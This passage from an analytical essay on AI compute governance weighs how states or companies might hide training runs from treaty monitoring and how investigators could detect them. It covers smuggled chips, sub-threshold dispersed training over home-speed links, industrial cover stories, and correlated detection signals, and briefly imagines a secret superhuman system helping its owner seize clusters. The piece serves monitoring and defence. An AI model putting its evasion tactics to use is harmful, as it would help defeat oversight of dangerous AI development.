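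The year's head start matters too. The servers in the Supermicro indictment allegedly reached China at a rate of about 29,000 H100e in three weeks (Liaw, one of the accused, has pleaded not guilty). At that pace, a single network would move about 500,000 H100e in a year, as much as the whole hidden programme has in the scenario. The scenario also has ten times as many chips in the world in 2029 as there were in 2025, so the same network would have far more stock to draw on by then.

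### How dangerous a small share could be

A quarter of one per cent of the total is 500,000 H100e, fifty times the size of the example cluster. At 40% utilisation it would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, or about 200 example runs. It would pass 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest ban threshold in any of the four proposals, in about two months. One critic of the plan argued that a small share of a huge total is a lot of compute, using the human brain as a comparison. If a brain does roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, then 1.5 million H100e matches 1.5 million brains. That estimate is contestable, and owning the hardware is not the same as knowing how to run a mind on it, but the critic is right about the scale.

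The project answers that a hidden programme's compute matters relative to everyone else's. Under Plan A, researchers publish their algorithms, so a hidden programme would learn the same techniques as its rivals but could not copy their chips. The plan therefore tries to get most progress from larger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculated that a hidden programme with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

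That figure depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, as a much cruder calculation shows. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute, or 100 million H100e, goes to AI research and development. A hidden programme with 500,000 has 200 times less. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so after some years the programme could match what the declared developers were able to train at the outset:

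years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement in algorithms)

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the 3-fold yearly improvement mentioned earlier and assumes a strict treaty would slow it to 1.5-fold.

| Hidden compute | Gap to declared research | Years at 3-fold a year | Years at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 200-fold | 4.8 | 13 |
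| 3 million H100e | 33-fold | 3.2 | 8.6 |

These numbers are consistent with the project's, because catching up with where the declared developers started does not give a decisive advantage. But if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, "more than a decade" becomes hard to believe, and a treaty that limited only chips would use up its safety margin in a few years.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued over this weakness. One predicted that unrestricted research would eventually produce an algorithm that could reach superhuman ability on modest hardware, and proposed limits on publication, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it without the other noticing. Secrecy would probably leave the algorithm with the two governments best able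 to run a hidden programme, which looks like a smaller problem than publishing it to every hidden programme in the world, but still a serious one.

Other critics think Plan A exaggerates the danger of a hidden programme, or at least worries about it for the wrong reason. One put the chance that spies would uncover such a programme above 70% and thought a military strike would follow, so neither government would take the risk. The same critic believed that chips mostly wear out after about five years. If so, a hidden programme that could not replace its chips would run out of hardware before its decade ended.

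This critic also preferred a plan in which governments dismantle the chip industry. Plan A involves building more enormous declared clusters, and a secretly trained system that was smarter than any other could help its owner seize some of them. Under the critic's plan there would be little to seize. A defender of Plan A countered that a hidden programme might matter more in a world with few other chips, because 100,000 of them would then be a large share. Both arguments seem sound to me only under certain conditions. A hidden programme is weakest where declared compute is plentiful and well guarded, and nobody knows how well governments would guard it.

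### Longer runs need fewer chips

A treaty that slowed AI would also give a hidden programme more time. Developers rarely train for very long, because someone who waits a few months can start with better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget, and finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth doing, in which each *g* is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor:

longest run = 1 ÷ (*g* for chips + *g* for algorithms + *g* for spending)

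At recent growth rates, this gives 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. Under the strict treaty that MIRI's researchers have proposed, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% for chips, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending, and the limit rises to 740 days. Over 740 days the example run needs far fewer chips:

10,000 chips × 90 days ÷ 740 days ≈ 1,200 chips

A cluster of 1,200 H100s draws between 1 and 2 MW, too little to stand out in images or utility records. The 10,000 H100e limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because in about two years a cluster of this size in one ordinary-looking building could break the two strictest proposed bans on training compute and pass the licensing thresholds of the other two proposals.

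The longer a secret programme runs, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 3% risk that an employee talks, a supplier grows suspicious or a spy gets in. The risk of at least one of these happening is about 9% over three months and about 52% over two years. Biopreparat went sixteen years without a major defector, which suggests that a repressive state can keep the monthly risk well below 3%.

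### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also divide the chips among many places. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 chips split among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site and would be willing to pay 30% more to do so. This is their main reason for favouring tracking chips over looking for buildings.

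MIRI's proposed treaty would set a much lower threshold, requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to register and accept monitoring. A site just under that limit draws 16 to 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as 15 to 22 homes by Scher and Thiergart's measure, and fits in a back room. Satellite images and utility records would not reveal it.

A network of separate sites can train a model by data parallelism, with each site training its own copy and occasionally exchanging compressed updates. Using a simulator built from published experiments, Rahman found that sites could take part over connections of less than 40 megabits per second, slower than an average American home connection. This weakens the test that Seferis and Fist proposed for cloud providers, which looks for heavy traffic between sites.

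The method wastes 2 to 10% of its compute because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and about 1% through compression. Averaging many copies that have learned different things causes the largest loss, which can be from 10 to 85%. Small sites also lack the memory for a large model, so the network trains a smaller one for longer than is efficient. At 10²⁵ FLOP, hardware for a dispersed run costs about three times as much as for a run in one place. The table gives Rahman's estimates for runs of up to two years that stay under MIRI's original limit. Its last column gives the compute needed to train an equally good model in one ordinary data centre.

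| Training compute | Rule or model at that level | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in MIRI's proposed treaty | $1.6 million | About 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Meta's Llama 3.1 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

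As a dispersed training run grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, its cost rises about 120-fold, but model quality improves only as much as it would with about three times more compute. Dispersed training is therefore a cheap way to get around low limits but a very poor way to reach the frontier. This is a problem for the strictest treaties, because they set the lowest limits.

These estimates are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute in the example run. Most of the simulator's settings come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters, and Rahman applies them to networks with up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer never runs short of fresh training data, which favours the evader. However, Covenant-72B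 compressed its messages about nine times more than he had first assumed, with little loss of quality, so that assumption was too cautious.

### What dispersal leaves exposed

Spreading the chips across more buildings makes each one less suspicious, but requires more chips, payments and people. Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states.

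| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory per unregistered cluster | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

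He recommends the first four. None of them rates better than "medium" against a state.

MIRI added the memory limit to close a gap in its treaty. The original rule counted only computing speed, so a small site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed could hold a surprisingly large model. The new rule also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI's April 2026 summary, this would force an evader to run five times as many sites at nearly double the cost. Rahman's fuller paper gives the same fivefold increase but estimates the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under either estimate, the rule makes dispersed training harder but doesn't prevent it.

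Chip records are the best remaining evidence, but they would have to be very complete. A registry that missed 1.5% of the chips in use at the end of 2025 would miss about 300,000 H100e. At the price per chip used earlier, the $31 million run needs fewer than 1,000 chips, and even the $3.8 billion run needs only about 110,000. Financial investigators would have a much better chance of detecting the larger run, because a company in a market economy would struggle to spend billions on AI hardware unnoticed, while $31 million is an ordinary purchase. A state can hide either sum in its budget.

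Staff may be the hardest part to hide. A dispersed run that used three times as many chips as the example cluster would need 30,000 chips, or nearly 1,900 sites with 16 chips each. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, the run's operators would face about 14 interruptions a day across those sites. MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites, whereas Rahman writes of hundreds or thousands. Even a few hundred would involve far more technicians than a single secure building. Rahman notes that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and he suggests a similar scheme for secret training runs.

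Random inspections would rarely find a hidden site. From 2011 to 2022, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year. At that rate, if 1,900 hidden sites sat among a million small server rooms, a year of random visits would have about a 3% chance of finding one. MIRI is right that one discovery could expose the rest through records and connections found on site, but inspectors would need a lead first. Training that uses newer methods can also continue when some sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at once.

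MIRI concludes that these measures together make a secret network "highly unlikely" to stay hidden. That seems fair for a network run by a company, but for one run by a state, the conclusion depends on the initial chip count being far more complete than any count so far.

### Combining two weak signals

If no single method is good enough, investigators can require several to agree. How much this helps depends on the base rate, the share of candidate sites that are hidden programmes.

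Take 1,000 candidate sites, about as many as there are large data centres in the world, and suppose that 5 of them are hidden programmes. One signal, such as unusual cooling equipment in satellite images, has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags:

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 hidden programmes
995 × 0.05 ≈ 50 innocent sites

A flagged site therefore has a 4.5 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 8% chance of being guilty. The signal is good, but innocent sites are so much more common that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than real finds.

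If investigators add a second signal with the same error rates, such as a flat electricity load, and keep only the sites that show both signals, about 4 hidden programmes and 2.5 innocent sites remain, assuming the signals are independent. The chance of guilt rises to 62%, but investigators now miss one programme in five, up from one in ten with the first signal alone. The next table shows how the chance of guilt changes with the base rate.

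| Hidden programmes | One signal | Two signals | Three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 sites | 8% | 62% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 sites | 2% | 24% | 85% |
| 5 in 20,000 sites | 0.4% | 7% | 59% |

Pilz and Heim estimate that there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and the last row uses a number in that range. Smaller sites help a concealer because each signal is weaker and there are more innocent sites to hide among.

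Whether 8% is good enough depends on whether the government has a right to inspect the flagged sites. If it does, ten inspection teams visiting two sites a week each could check all 54 in under three weeks, and each inspection would take up a morning of an innocent owner's time. If it doesn't, it would have to accuse someone based on the signals alone, and even at 62% more than a third of its accusations would be false. This makes Plan A's phrase "unambiguous evidence" very important, because a programme could be under strong suspicion for years and still count as hidden.

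### When one cover story fools several checks

The increase from 8% to 62% depends entirely on the signals being independent. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that images and power records are independent, which is reasonable when a site resembles an ordinary building by accident.

The two signals are not independent, even among innocent sites. A cryptocurrency mine is full of computers, which give it both heavy cooling and a flat power load, so a mine that triggers the first signal will probably trigger the second. If half of the 50 innocent sites flagged by the images are mines, smelters and similar facilities, 25 innocent sites remain after the second signal instead of 2.5, and the chance that a site flagged by both signals is guilty is only 14%.

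A good front makes requiring both signals less effective. Suppose that two of the five programmes are inside working steel plants. The furnaces explain the substation, the cooling towers and the constant load, so neither signal distinguishes these two sites from other steel plants. Investigators who require both signals would then catch about half of the programmes instead of four-fifths. A thermal camera would not help, because steel plants also give off a lot of heat.

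The historical and criminal cases suggest that fronts usually rely on one cover story that answers many questions. A feed plant explained why Al Hakam had fermenters, and deep-sea mining explained why the Glomar Explorer looked strange. The people accused in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared false leases for one audit and dummy servers for another, so the two audits were less independent than they looked. A cloud company would be a better front than any of these because it has a legitimate reason to own the chips, fast network and cooling and to employ the engineers, and only some of its customers would need to be fake.

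Investigators should therefore look for signals that the cover story can't explain, rather than just more signals. In Iraq, that signal was the foreign supplier's record of the growth medium. For AI, the equivalents are a chip maker's delivery list and the source of a tenant's rent money. A delivery of 5,000 AI chips to the owner of a steel plant deserves an inspection even if the images and power bills look exactly like steelmaking. If a state controls its own banks, utilities and airspace, investigators have only the foreign supplier's records, which don't cover chips made domestically.
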